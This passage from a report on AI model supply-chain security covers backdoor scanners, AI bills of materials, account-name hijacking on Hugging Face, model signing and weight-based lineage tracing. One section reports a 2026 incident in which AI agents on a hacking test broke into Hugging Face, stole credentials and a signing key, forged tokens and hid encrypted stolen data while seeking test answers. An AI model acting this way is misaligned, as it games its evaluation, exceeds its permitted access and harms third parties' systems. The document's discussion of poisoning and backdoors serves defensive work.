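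The same scanner is far more useful when the model's owner already has reason to suspect a backdoor. Suppose D's publisher announces that the dataset was poisoned, and the owner of a model trained on it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a backdoor. That chance rises to about 96% if the scanner flags the model and falls to about 1% if it doesn't. These figures assume that the scanner is just as accurate on this kind of backdoor, which the owner would need to check.

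An owner who confirms a backdoor still has a damaged model. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, and that part of the backdoor may remain after an attempted repair. F's publisher would do better to retrain from B without the poisoned examples.

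## AI bills of materials

Once someone confirms that a model has a backdoor, everyone who built on it needs to know. Software companies have a similar problem when a common library turns out to have a flaw. Many keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in each program, and search it for the flawed library. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to the list.

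### From software components to models

The *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from other countries, sets out what an ordinary SBOM should contain. Eight fields describe each component: its name, version, producer and licence, identifiers for looking it up in databases, a hash, the algorithm that computed the hash, and the components it depends on. Nine more fields describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it and when. A component can have components of its own, so the list is nested.

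CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs in order to operate. This definition fits a library, because a program that uses the library fails without it. But M runs without F and G, and the people who use M may never have downloaded either. An AIBOM therefore needs another kind of link, from a model to whatever its publisher built it from. It also needs fields for training data, which most programs don't have. CISA leaves these additions to other guidance, but it treats AI as software, so an AIBOM should extend the ordinary SBOM rather than replace it.

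### CycloneDX and SPDX

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, and both now have fields for AI. One of them, CycloneDX, comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard that covers machine learning models.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component with a section called "pedigree" for its ancestors and another for its model card. Datasets are separate components that the model's entry can refer to. CycloneDX publishes an example for a text-to-speech model, and an invented entry for M on the same pattern could look like this:

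```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "merge-account",
  "name": "M",
  "version": "c41e9a7",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "F",
        "version": "7be02d5",
        "externalReferences": [
          { "type": "model-card", "url": "F.cyclonedx.json" }
        ]
      },
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
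        "name": "G",
        "version": "19fd3c8"
      }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "task": "text-generation", "datasets": [] }
  }
}
```

The version numbers are shortened commit hashes, so the entry identifies the exact state of F and G that went into the merge. Hugging Face's base_model field gives only a name. The dataset list is empty because merging involves no training. D should be listed in F's own record, which this entry links to, but if F's publisher never wrote one, the merge's origins can't be traced past F. The entry also omits how much of each parent went into the merge, although CycloneDX allows a link to a separate record of how a component was made.

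SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has separate sets of fields, called profiles, for models and datasets. According to SPDX, these cover details such as a model's architecture and training data, and how a dataset was collected and processed. An SPDX record is a graph in which each link has a type. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, reports that the release candidate for version 3.1 has 76 link types, up from 59.

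A graph should suit model descent well, but SPDX doesn't require anyone to record that descent. SPDX's *AI*, the page for the model profile, has two conformance rules, both about licences. Every model needs one statement of the licence its publisher declared and one of the licence the record's author believes applies. SPDX's *Dataset* has the same rules for datasets. A record of M could satisfy these rules without mentioning F or G.

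### The G7 agencies' minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which lists 50 elements that an AIBOM should contain, grouped into seven clusters. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven G7 countries wrote it with the European Commission. France's agency, ANSSI, announced it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

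| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system, including its components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, description, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, hash, origin, sensitivity and licence |
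| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on |
| Security properties | 4 | Security measures, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures of security and day-to-day operation |

The agencies state that the listed elements are not mandatory and create no legal requirements, and that others may need to extend the list for a particular industry or country.

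The Models cluster covers lineage only as part of its "Model description" element, along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. The agencies' examples of lineage are the earlier model that someone fine-tuned or distilled, and any known derivatives. Including distillation improves on Hugging Face's family trees, which have no link for it. The examples don't mention merges, adapters or quantized copies, though the agencies say the examples aren't exhaustive. A publisher could describe only the model's strengths, leave out its parents, and still appear to have completed the element.

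The Metadata cluster has a more structured place for lineage. The agencies define a dependency more broadly than CISA does, so it can also record that one software component largely derives from another. M's publisher could list F and G this way.

Datasets are covered better. A dataset's provenance element records its creator, its sources, and how it was collected, processed and labelled. Its dependency element lists the software used to make it and any dataset it largely derives from. The hash is especially useful for D. If D's publisher removes the harmful examples, the current version's hash will no longer match the one in F's record, so an investigator will know that F was trained on a different version. The hash can also confirm whether a saved copy is the version F used, though it can't restore that version.

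The agencies also write that an AI bill of materials is not enough on its own to make the supply chain more secure, and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools.

In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson support AIBOMs but criticise this list. They count 48 elements in it, but don't explain how they reached that number. They argue that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so he is not neutral on whether AIBOMs are worthwhile, but he has seen what makes such a standard usable. The memo's own suggested list has a separate field for model lineage.

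### What 97,940 generated records contain

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of an AIBOM can be filled in from what publishers already provide on Hugging Face. The study started with 2,942,466 public models and kept those with more than 100 downloads. An OWASP tool then generated a CycloneDX record for each model from its metadata, model card and configuration, which produced 97,940 scored records. The publishers didn't write these AIBOMs themselves, so the number of records doesn't measure adoption.

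The tool gives each record a score out of 100:

score = P × Σ (fields present / fields in the category) × points for the category

P is a penalty for missing fields that the tool classifies as critical or important. For example, a record missing two or three critical fields loses 10% of its score, and one missing four or more loses 20%. A record missing five or more important fields loses another 5%.

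| Category | Maximum points | Average coverage | Average points before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

The average points add up to 57.00, but penalties lower the mean score to 54.31. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, and 269 models reached the top score. Many of those were GGUF copies of well-known models, so a record for a quantized copy like Q could be among the highest-scoring on the hub.

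The scores are probably too high to reflect how well models are documented. The required fields include the format's name and version and a serial number, which the tool fills in for every record, so a model gets 20 points even if its publisher has documented nothing. Nearly every record also had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) had meaningful content, and the rest were placeholders.

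Some of the gaps, however, may come from the tool itself. None of the 97,940 records listed an intended use, although at least some publishers of models with over 100 downloads had very likely described one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

The study found datasets listed in 38,542 records, or 39.35%. Some of the other records may be for merges and quantized copies, which don't need training data of their own, so the share of trained models with a listed dataset is probably higher. Models that cited a research paper listed a dataset 64.93% of the time, compared with 35.35% for the rest. The study's results don't include a field for parent models, so they don't show how many records could be used to trace a model to its base.

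The score measures whether a field is filled in, and the tool doesn't check whether the contents are true. F's record would score the same if its publisher had listed a harmless dataset or the generic name "imagefolder" instead of D. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to treat the existence of an AIBOM as evidence that it is complete.

Tools for writing AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) are spreading. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) reported four new tools in five weeks that autumn, then another that reads metadata from PyTorch and safetensors files. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that says it already keeps AIBOMs internally. But a tool that reads a weights file can report little more than what somebody put there, and tensor names and shapes don't reveal what data the model was trained on.

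### Would an AIBOM have warned the application's owner?

For an AIBOM to protect the owner of the application that runs Q, five things have to happen:

1. The records list everything that went into Q, including D.
2. What they list is true.
3. Somebody discovers that D is poisoned.
4. A public warning identifies D.
5. The owner matches the warning to Q's records and acts on it.

Complete records are unlikely at present, both because of the gaps that Erfan and colleagues measured and because some suppliers withhold information. Friedman and Leiserson say that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. They also expect lineage to be hard to document precisely after a merge or extensive retraining. CISA wants SBOM authors to state whether a missing fact is unknown or deliberately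 withheld.

An AIBOM can contain false information. A tool that builds one from a repository's metadata copies any false entries, including any in the unverified base_model field. A signature shows who signed a record and whether it has changed since, but not whether its contents were correct. CISA's minimum elements don't cover accuracy or completeness. For ordinary software, CISA suggests analysis tools that can find unlisted components in the finished program. For models, comparing weights can sometimes reveal an unlisted parent, but nobody has a similar way to recover a full list of training datasets.

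The usefulness of an AIBOM depends largely on whether the publisher is honest. The person who made F did not know that D was poisoned and had no reason to hide its use, so an AIBOM could work well in that case. An attacker who plants a backdoor in their own model will leave the poisoned data out of the record.

An AIBOM doesn't record whether a component is good or bad, so the discovery that D is poisoned has to come from somewhere else. Backdoor scanners are still unreliable. There is also no published case of someone releasing a model with backdoored weights to harm real users, so the warning system would have had no warnings to send so far.

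Even after a discovery, it isn't clear where the warning would go. Companies usually match their SBOMs against catalogues of software flaws such as CVE. The CVE entries described earlier for PyTorch, Transformers, Diffusers and llama-cpp-python all concern bugs in programs, including programs that load models, and none concerns a backdoor in a particular model's weights. The G7 list has an element for links to databases of known vulnerabilities in a model or system, but its only example is a link to the provider's own security page. Neither the agencies nor Friedman and Leiserson point to a public database of backdoored weights, and with no known cases, such a database would be almost empty. Warnings about malicious repositories have mostly been reports by security companies and a notice that Hugging Face has disabled the page.

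Standard vulnerability warnings also fit models poorly. An entry for a software flaw normally lists the affected versions, and often the version that fixes it. Someone who reports a backdoor in F can identify F but can't list the models others have made from it. CISA recommends machine-readable advisories in which a producer states whether a flaw affects its product. M's publisher couldn't honestly say that M was unaffected without testing it, because nobody can reliably predict whether the backdoor survived the merge. Even after testing M with today's scanners, the publisher might not know.

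Matching the warning to the records is easiest when the warning includes a hash, but a hash identifies only an exact copy. Q's hash is unrelated to F's, so the owner has to work back through the lineage entries, which often depend on names. Friedman and Leiserson point out that model names aren't unique and that people abbreviate them, and that hashing is difficult for very large datasets or collections that keep changing. A company that updates its AIBOM only when it releases new software may also miss a model or dataset that changed between releases.

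An owner who finds D in Q's history still has to decide whether to replace Q immediately, which might break the product, or keep it running while they test for a backdoor that may not be there.

The chance of a useful warning is the product of the chances of the five steps, where each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the records are complete 40% of the time, and true in 90% of those cases. There is then a 10% chance that somebody discovers the poisoning, a 50% chance that a warning identifies D, and a 50% chance that the owner acts on it:

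0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.009, or 0.9%

Complete records would raise this to about 2.3%. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% without improving the records would raise it to 4.5%. If discovery is roughly this rare, better detection would help more than better records, although improving either makes improving the other more valuable.

### The case for partial records

Friedman and Leiserson write that AIBOM data lets organisations understand and respond quickly to new information about risks, though it won't significantly improve customers' security by itself. They think even a gap in the record is useful if it is disclosed, because the organisation then knows where it can't rule out a problem.

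Suppose a company runs 200 models when someone announces that F has a backdoor. Without records, it has to investigate all 200. Now suppose 120 models have records marked as complete, five of which list F as an ancestor, and the other 80 have records marked as incomplete. The company can deal with the five at once, investigate the 80 next, and leave the remaining 115 until last. This reduces the urgent search from 200 models to 85.

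This saving depends on the complete-looking records being right. If 3% of those 115 records omit F, the company will have wrongly ruled out three or four affected models. CISA says that users of ordinary software should be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if their SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. An AIBOM can't support that conclusion until lineage records are much better.

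A narrower search also makes scanning more worthwhile. A positive result is much more credible when the owner already has reason to suspect a backdoor, such as an AIBOM that lists F. The company could also run a test on five models that would be too slow and expensive to run on all 200.

The argument is strongest for the ordinary software in an AI system. When the Transformers configuration flaw became public in June 2026, a company with a list of its software could have quickly checked whether it was running an affected version, because software components have clear version numbers and a public warning identified the flaw. Friedman and Leiserson insist that every AIBOM should include a full SBOM, and for now that part is likely to be the most useful.

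An AIBOM can't show how a system behaves at a given moment, because an agent may fetch documents or call outside services that weren't part of the system when the record was written.

### Who has to keep these records?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act contains the most direct duty. CISA notes that manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, must provide an SBOM in their technical documentation. The main duties apply from December 2027. Shortly before the Act was adopted, Germany's cybersecurity agency explained in slides that manufacturers must maintain the SBOM and use it to manage vulnerabilities (BSI, 2024). They must give it to market surveillance authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so customers may never see it.

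The Act also doesn't require the SBOM to go deeper than the top-level dependencies. Even if a regulator counted model weights as a component, the application's SBOM would have to include Q but not M, F or D. The Act exempts people who share open-source software outside any commercial activity, which would include many of the hobbyists who publish merges and quantized copies.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with training data. Friedman and Leiserson note that its Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, requires documentation of training datasets and their origins, although it doesn't require an AIBOM as such. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, contrasts the voluntary G7 guidance with the Act's parallel duties, which become binding once they take effect. Separate rules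 cover developers of general-purpose models. Those who release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training data.

In the US, CISA states that its minimum elements create no new requirements, but some sectors have their own rules. Makers of internet-connected medical devices, for example, must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM when they apply for approval. Friedman and Leiserson propose a broader duty through government purchasing. Their draft wording would give an official 540 days to settle the minimum contents of an AIBOM, and another 180 days to change purchasing rules so that contracts for AI systems include one. A company that sold the application to the government would then need a record for Q, but the volunteers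 who published F, M and Q would still have no duty to supply the information needed for it.

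## Publisher identity, signatures and signed training records

Even if a complete bill of materials lists M as Q's parent, the application's owner still has to check three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: who published the files in M's repository, whether those files have changed since, and whether the publisher really made them from F and G.

| Question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
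|---|---|---|
| Who published this file? | A verified account or a signature | Whether the publisher is honest and careful |
| Has it changed since? | A hash, a pinned revision or a signature | Whether it was safe in the first place |
| How did the publisher make it? | An attestation, a signed statement of the inputs and the process | Whether the inputs were safe |

A verified account is one whose owner the hub has identified. Verification helps against lookalike names such as "EleuterAI" for "EleutherAI", but someone who steals the owner's password can upload files under the verified name.

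A hash shows only whether two files are identical. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The user needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably also replace a hash published on the same page.

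### Account names that change hands

In 2025 Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that an attacker could take over a trusted account name on Hugging Face without stealing a password. When a user or organisation deleted its account, the name became available again. An attacker could register it and upload a model under the old model's name, and any program that still requested the old model would then download the attacker's files.

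If a company deletes its account, programs that load its models fail for a while, which might lead somebody to investigate. If the company moves its models to a new account first, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new account, so the programs keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the programs load the stranger's version, with no interruption to warn anyone.

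Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues included models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered an abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. Both services ran the model, which gave the researchers access to the environment it ran in. Vertex AI had displayed such models with a green tick, which meant Google had checked that the model would run on the service, but not who owned the account.

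The researchers also found that thousands of open-source projects contain names that a stranger could register. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it described no fix by either company and wrote that the risk remained.

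Users can protect themselves by pinning a revision, which means requesting a specific commit hash along with the repository's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that this works even if someone else takes over the name. The new owner's repository has a different history, so a request for the old commit should fail, and the program doesn't run the new owner's files. Unit 42 also recommends keeping scanned copies of important models in private storage, which avoids the failed download.

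### How model signing works

A commit hash identifies a set of files but doesn't prove who made them. A digital signature can do both. Software companies have long signed their programs, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group known as OpenSSF, has extended the practice to models. OpenSSF (2025) announced a specification for signing models, and a project called Sigstore provides tools for doing it. Signing a model takes four steps:

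1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's repository.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that gives each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. Any change to a listed file changes its hash, so one signature protects all the files.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor.

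Traditionally, a publisher signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A publisher who loses control of the private key has to replace it and tell everyone. Google (2025) explains that Sigstore avoids this by tying the signature to an identity, which can be a developer's login or an automated process, so nobody has to guard a key for years. OpenSSF's specification also allows ordinary key pairs and works with models of any format or size.

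The user's software accepts the model only if three things are true:

- the signature on the manifest is valid
- the signer is the one the user expected
- h(fileᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i, where h(fileᵢ) is the hash of the downloaded file and hᵢ is the hash in the manifest

To check a model's signature, the user has to supply the expected signer. The example command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes the identity that supposedly signed the model. The attacker behind the fake OpenAI privacy filter could have validly signed it under their own identity, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid, without checking that it was OpenAI's, would not have rejected it. When a volunteer made the copy, as with Q, the user often doesn't know whose signature to expect.

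The manifest covers every file, so an outsider who changed the chat template or configuration would invalidate the signature. But Mir2k, who added malicious instructions to the templates of two models days after uploading them, was their publisher and could have signed the new versions.

Publishers who monitor the public log can find signatures that an attacker made using their identity. Like account names, identities can also pass to new owners. If a publisher signs with an email address and later lets the domain expire, the domain's next owner may be able to sign with the same address.

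OpenSSF thanks contributors at Google, HiddenLayer, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft for helping to build the system, but their involvement doesn't show that these companies sign their models. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signing software's October release, is still marked "alpha", an early stage of development.

Google's approach lets users trust that a model's files are the ones the publisher signed, but a publisher with perfectly secure computers can still train on a poisoned dataset. Google's claim that the approach guarantees each user can trust the model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

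### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the production systems that run its services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine for processing datasets, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the hub), and it checked that its own published software was clean. It didn't yet know whose agent was responsible.

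The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. According to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

In a later technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to many agents running an internal research model, with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached production software.

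Before that, an agent had found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts could write to the hub. Those credentials would probably have been enough to replace files in the users' repositories without breaking into Hugging Face.

OpenAI doesn't report any change to a public model, but it describes an agent reusing a public dataset repository to store stolen private data, which the agent had encrypted and split into five parts. OpenAI doesn't say whose repository this was or whether it already contained anything, so it's hard to tell whether this conflicts with Hugging Face's finding about public datasets.

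The agents were looking for test answers, so they had little reason to alter anyone's model. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a simulation. Someone else with the same access might have been less careful or have wanted to plant a backdoor.

### What signatures would have added

If the agents had replaced the weights of a popular model, a user with a hash from an earlier download could have noticed, but a new user would have had nothing to compare against. Even a pinned revision depends on the hub to return the right files, which an intruder deep inside the hub's systems might be able to prevent.

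A signature from the model's publisher would have been much harder to fake, because Hugging Face wouldn't have held the credentials needed to make it. The agents could have changed the weights and everything on the model's page, but they couldn't have signed the new files as the publisher. New users could have detected the change on their first download. Existing users could also have checked the models they already had without relying on Hugging Face's investigation of itself.

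This works only if users already expect a signature. Otherwise an attacker who replaces the weights can also delete the signature, and the result looks like an ordinary unsigned model. Somebody also has to run the check. None of the comments on the Caffe model with the wrong hash mentioned the mismatch.

An attacker can also break into the system that does the signing. During the July incident, agents stole a signing key from a software service inside OpenAI and used it to give themselves administrator access. They also forged an access token with signing material taken from Hugging Face. An attacker could steal a model-signing key in the same way, although these keys only controlled access to systems.

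Sigstore's approach leaves fewer long-lived keys to steal, but if the signing identity belongs to an automated process, whoever controls that process may be able to get a valid signature. In July the agents triggered one of Hugging Face's automated build processes and ran their own code in it. If a process like that had signed models, an intruder might have used it to sign an altered one.

In the same incident, an agent made a software store inside OpenAI return the agent's own file under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the file. A job that checked it against a known hash, or for the right publisher's signature, would have rejected it.

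### Why a parent's hash doesn't carry over

A derived model has different weights from its parent, so it has a different hash. Even after a light fine-tune, the new hash is no more similar to the parent's than an unrelated model's hash would be.

Someone therefore has to state the link. An attestation for M could contain:

- inputs: h(F) and h(G)
- process: an equal merge, with the name and version of the software
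- output: h(M)
- the signature of whoever is making the statement

Other people can sometimes check the statement for a merge or a quantized copy by repeating the work, since the same software with the same inputs and settings should normally produce an identical file. Training is much harder to repeat because it is expensive and usually involves random choices. Graphics processors can also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the result, so most people have to rely on whoever ran the training.

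In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures cover a model's files but not the origin of its training data. He proposes an unbroken chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer the model gives. People can sign CycloneDX and SPDX records, and some tools already do, so the draft's claim that these formats offer no cryptographic verification is too strong.

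### AIBoMGen

A publisher can sign a false statement, so *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the training platform make the statement instead. The prototype, built at Ghent University, treats the platform as a neutral observer.

A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings. The platform then trains the model in an isolated container on its own machine. It hashes the inputs and outputs and records the hashes in an attestation in the in-toto format. It also writes an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in the CycloneDX format, signs both documents and stores them with the model. Anyone can later check the signatures and compare a file's hash with the recorded one.

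Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code might interfere with the record. This restriction makes the record more believable but the platform much less useful. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using TensorFlow, so it could not have produced any of the language models in the example chain.

Writing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, however long the training lasted. That added 3% to a 13.1-second run with five passes through the data, and less than 0.2% to a 231-second run with 100 passes. These were small jobs on a single machine, and larger files take longer to hash. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 500-gigabyte dataset would take a little over eight minutes, which is still very little compared with days of training.

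The guarantee holds only if the platform's operator is honest and nobody breaks out of the container, bypasses the platform's controls or steals its signing key. The prototype signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, and they describe stronger isolation and safer key storage as ways to reduce the other risks.

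They also state that the platform won't detect a poisoned dataset in a valid format, because it checks the data's structure and not its content or intent.

A dishonest developer could also train a backdoor into a model elsewhere, upload it as the starting model, and train it briefly on clean data. The platform would accurately record the brief training. The record would include the starting model's hash, so a careful reader could notice that it matched no public base model, but nothing on the platform would explain where the model came from. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatically linking records into a full lineage to future work.

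### Evidence from secure hardware

AIBoMGen's users have to trust the platform's operator, but other systems use hardware to reduce the need for that trust. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor can sign evidence of which program ran there. Vandendriessche and colleagues compare AIBoMGen with three hardware-based systems, Atlas, Laminator and AICert.

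| System | Source of the evidence | What it records | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The platform | Hashes of inputs and outputs, settings, software environment | Fixed types of training, trust in the operator |
| Atlas | Protected area on Intel processors | Steps in training and use, kept in a permanent log | Special hardware, no standard AIBOM format |
| Laminator | Protected area on a processor | Facts about a model's training, behaviour and statistics | Its own format, hard to add to existing systems |
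| AICert | A security chip that records what a machine starts up with | Training settings, dataset hashes, final weights | Little detail about what happens during training, its own format |

Vandendriessche and colleagues describe these drawbacks of the hardware systems while arguing for a rival design. They also mention cost, dependence on particular suppliers, and past attacks that extracted secrets from protected areas on Intel processors. These are real problems, but AIBoMGen's reliance on one operator is at least as serious if that operator also sells the model.

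Protected hardware doesn't necessarily give developers more freedom either. AICert, from Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, supports fine-tuning only inside a container prepared in advance. Protected hardware could in principle run a developer's own code, but the evidence would then show only that this code ran, and somebody would still have to read it to find out what it did. Vandendriessche and colleagues see the two approaches as compatible and suggest running AIBoMGen's training inside protected hardware in future.

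The hardware approach also doesn't show whether the training data is safe. A processor can prove that a program trained on a file with a particular hash, but if that file was D, the resulting model may have D's backdoor.

### The example chain with signatures

If a platform like AIBoMGen supported language models and F's publisher used it, F's record would have a valid signature and list the hashes of B, D and F. The publisher could also sign F itself. Every check would succeed, but F would still have the backdoor it learned from D.

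The record would become useful once somebody discovered the poisoning, because it includes D's hash. F's publisher couldn't change the record to name a different dataset without being detected, because the platform's signature would no longer match.

Suppose the publishers of G and Q also provide signed records, but M's publisher makes the merge on a home computer and uploads it without a signed record.

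| Link | Signed record? | What the application's owner can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| B and D to F | Yes | F came from B and this version of D |
| B and the adapter to G | Yes | G came from B and this adapter |
| F and G to M | No | Nothing |
| M to Q | Yes | Q came from this copy of M |

The owner can trace Q back to M but no further, so they can't connect it to D, even though three of the four links have signed records. Nothing is wrong with F's record, but it doesn't mention M because F's publisher had no part in the merge and may not know that it happened. Q's publisher can't supply the missing information, since they can truthfully confirm only that they quantized a file called M.

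M's model card might help even without a signature. If it lists F and G and gives the settings, an investigator can repeat the merge and compare the hashes. A match would be better evidence than a signature, because it wouldn't depend on the publisher's honesty. If the card lists only G, the investigator probably couldn't reproduce M from G alone. They would then have good reason to suspect that something else went into the merge, but they couldn't tell from the hashes what it was.

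## Working out a model's parents from its weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little, so an investigator may be able to work out from M's weights what else went into it, which isn't possible with hashes. Researchers can often identify a model's ancestors by comparing weights, even when the publisher named no parent, as with most models on Hugging Face. They usually compare weight fingerprints, which are compact summaries of each model's weights.

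### Why descent leaves traces

Training from scratch starts with random weights and changes them over a very large number of steps. Fine-tuning starts with already trained weights and usually takes far fewer steps. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020), fine-tuning language models took between 100 and 10,000 steps and left the weights much closer to their starting values than two random sets of weights are to each other. *ZipLLM* (2025) reports the same pattern in newer models. The differences between Llama-3.1-8B and three of its fine-tunes were small and centred on zero, while those between Llama and Mistral-family models were much larger.

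The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and measures how far two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two models' weights point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means no relationship. Suppose a base model has three weights, 1.00, −0.50 and 0.20, and a fine-tune has 1.02, −0.49 and 0.21. Their score is above 0.999. An unrelated model with weights of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50 scores 0 against the base, because the products of their matching weights, 0.20, −0.30 and 0.10, add up to 0. With billions of weights, unrelated models nearly always score close to 0.

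Real fine-tunes score about as high as the invented one. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports similarities of 0.9993 and 0.9975 between Llama-3-8B and two of its fine-tunes, and of 0.9999 and 0.9998 between Qwen2.5-7B and two of its fine-tunes.

### How modelDNA identifies a base model

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a free tool that compares a model with a library of 37 base models. It works in four steps:

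1. It reads a sample of the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes. The sampled positions depend on each matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape.
2. It computes four signals: the sampled weights themselves, the spread of the weights in each layer, the small vectors that rescale or shift values inside the network, and the largest singular values of some matrices (numbers that describe a matrix's strongest patterns).
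3. It compares these signals with the stored fingerprints of the 37 base models.
4. It combines the four similarities into a probability of descent and gives a verdict.

The probability comes from a standard formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄))

Each s is a similarity and each w is its importance. None of the ws can be negative, so a closer match never lowers the probability. If the tool can't compute a similarity, it uses the average for unrelated models. It reports descent only when p is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it describes the evidence as suggestive and doesn't name a parent, because its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

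The tool can also read GGUF files. One 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its full-precision parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does, so the tool can identify a 4-bit copy's base model but may not be able to tell whether someone also fine-tuned the copy.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose publishers had documented their parents. They scored 13 of these against eight candidate bases and left out two that they expected the tool to have trouble with. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. One of the two excluded models had 16 layers added, and the tool found no match for it. The other was a quantized copy in a format the tool can't fully read, and the tool abstained.

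This test is very small. A tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 107 of them. With a 2.8% error rate, comparing a model with 37 unrelated bases would produce at least one false match about 65% of the time, assuming independent errors. The real rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show that. The highest-scoring unrelated pair reached 0.66, which is inside the range where the tool abstains, although the paper describes that range as empty. The developers set the formula's weights using artificial models, and they advise users to trust the verdicts and rankings more than the exact probabilities.

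Other studies support using weights to identify a model's parents. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models using only their weights. One measure separated unrelated families, and a second distinguished between models that shared a base.

### Recovering the proportions of a merge

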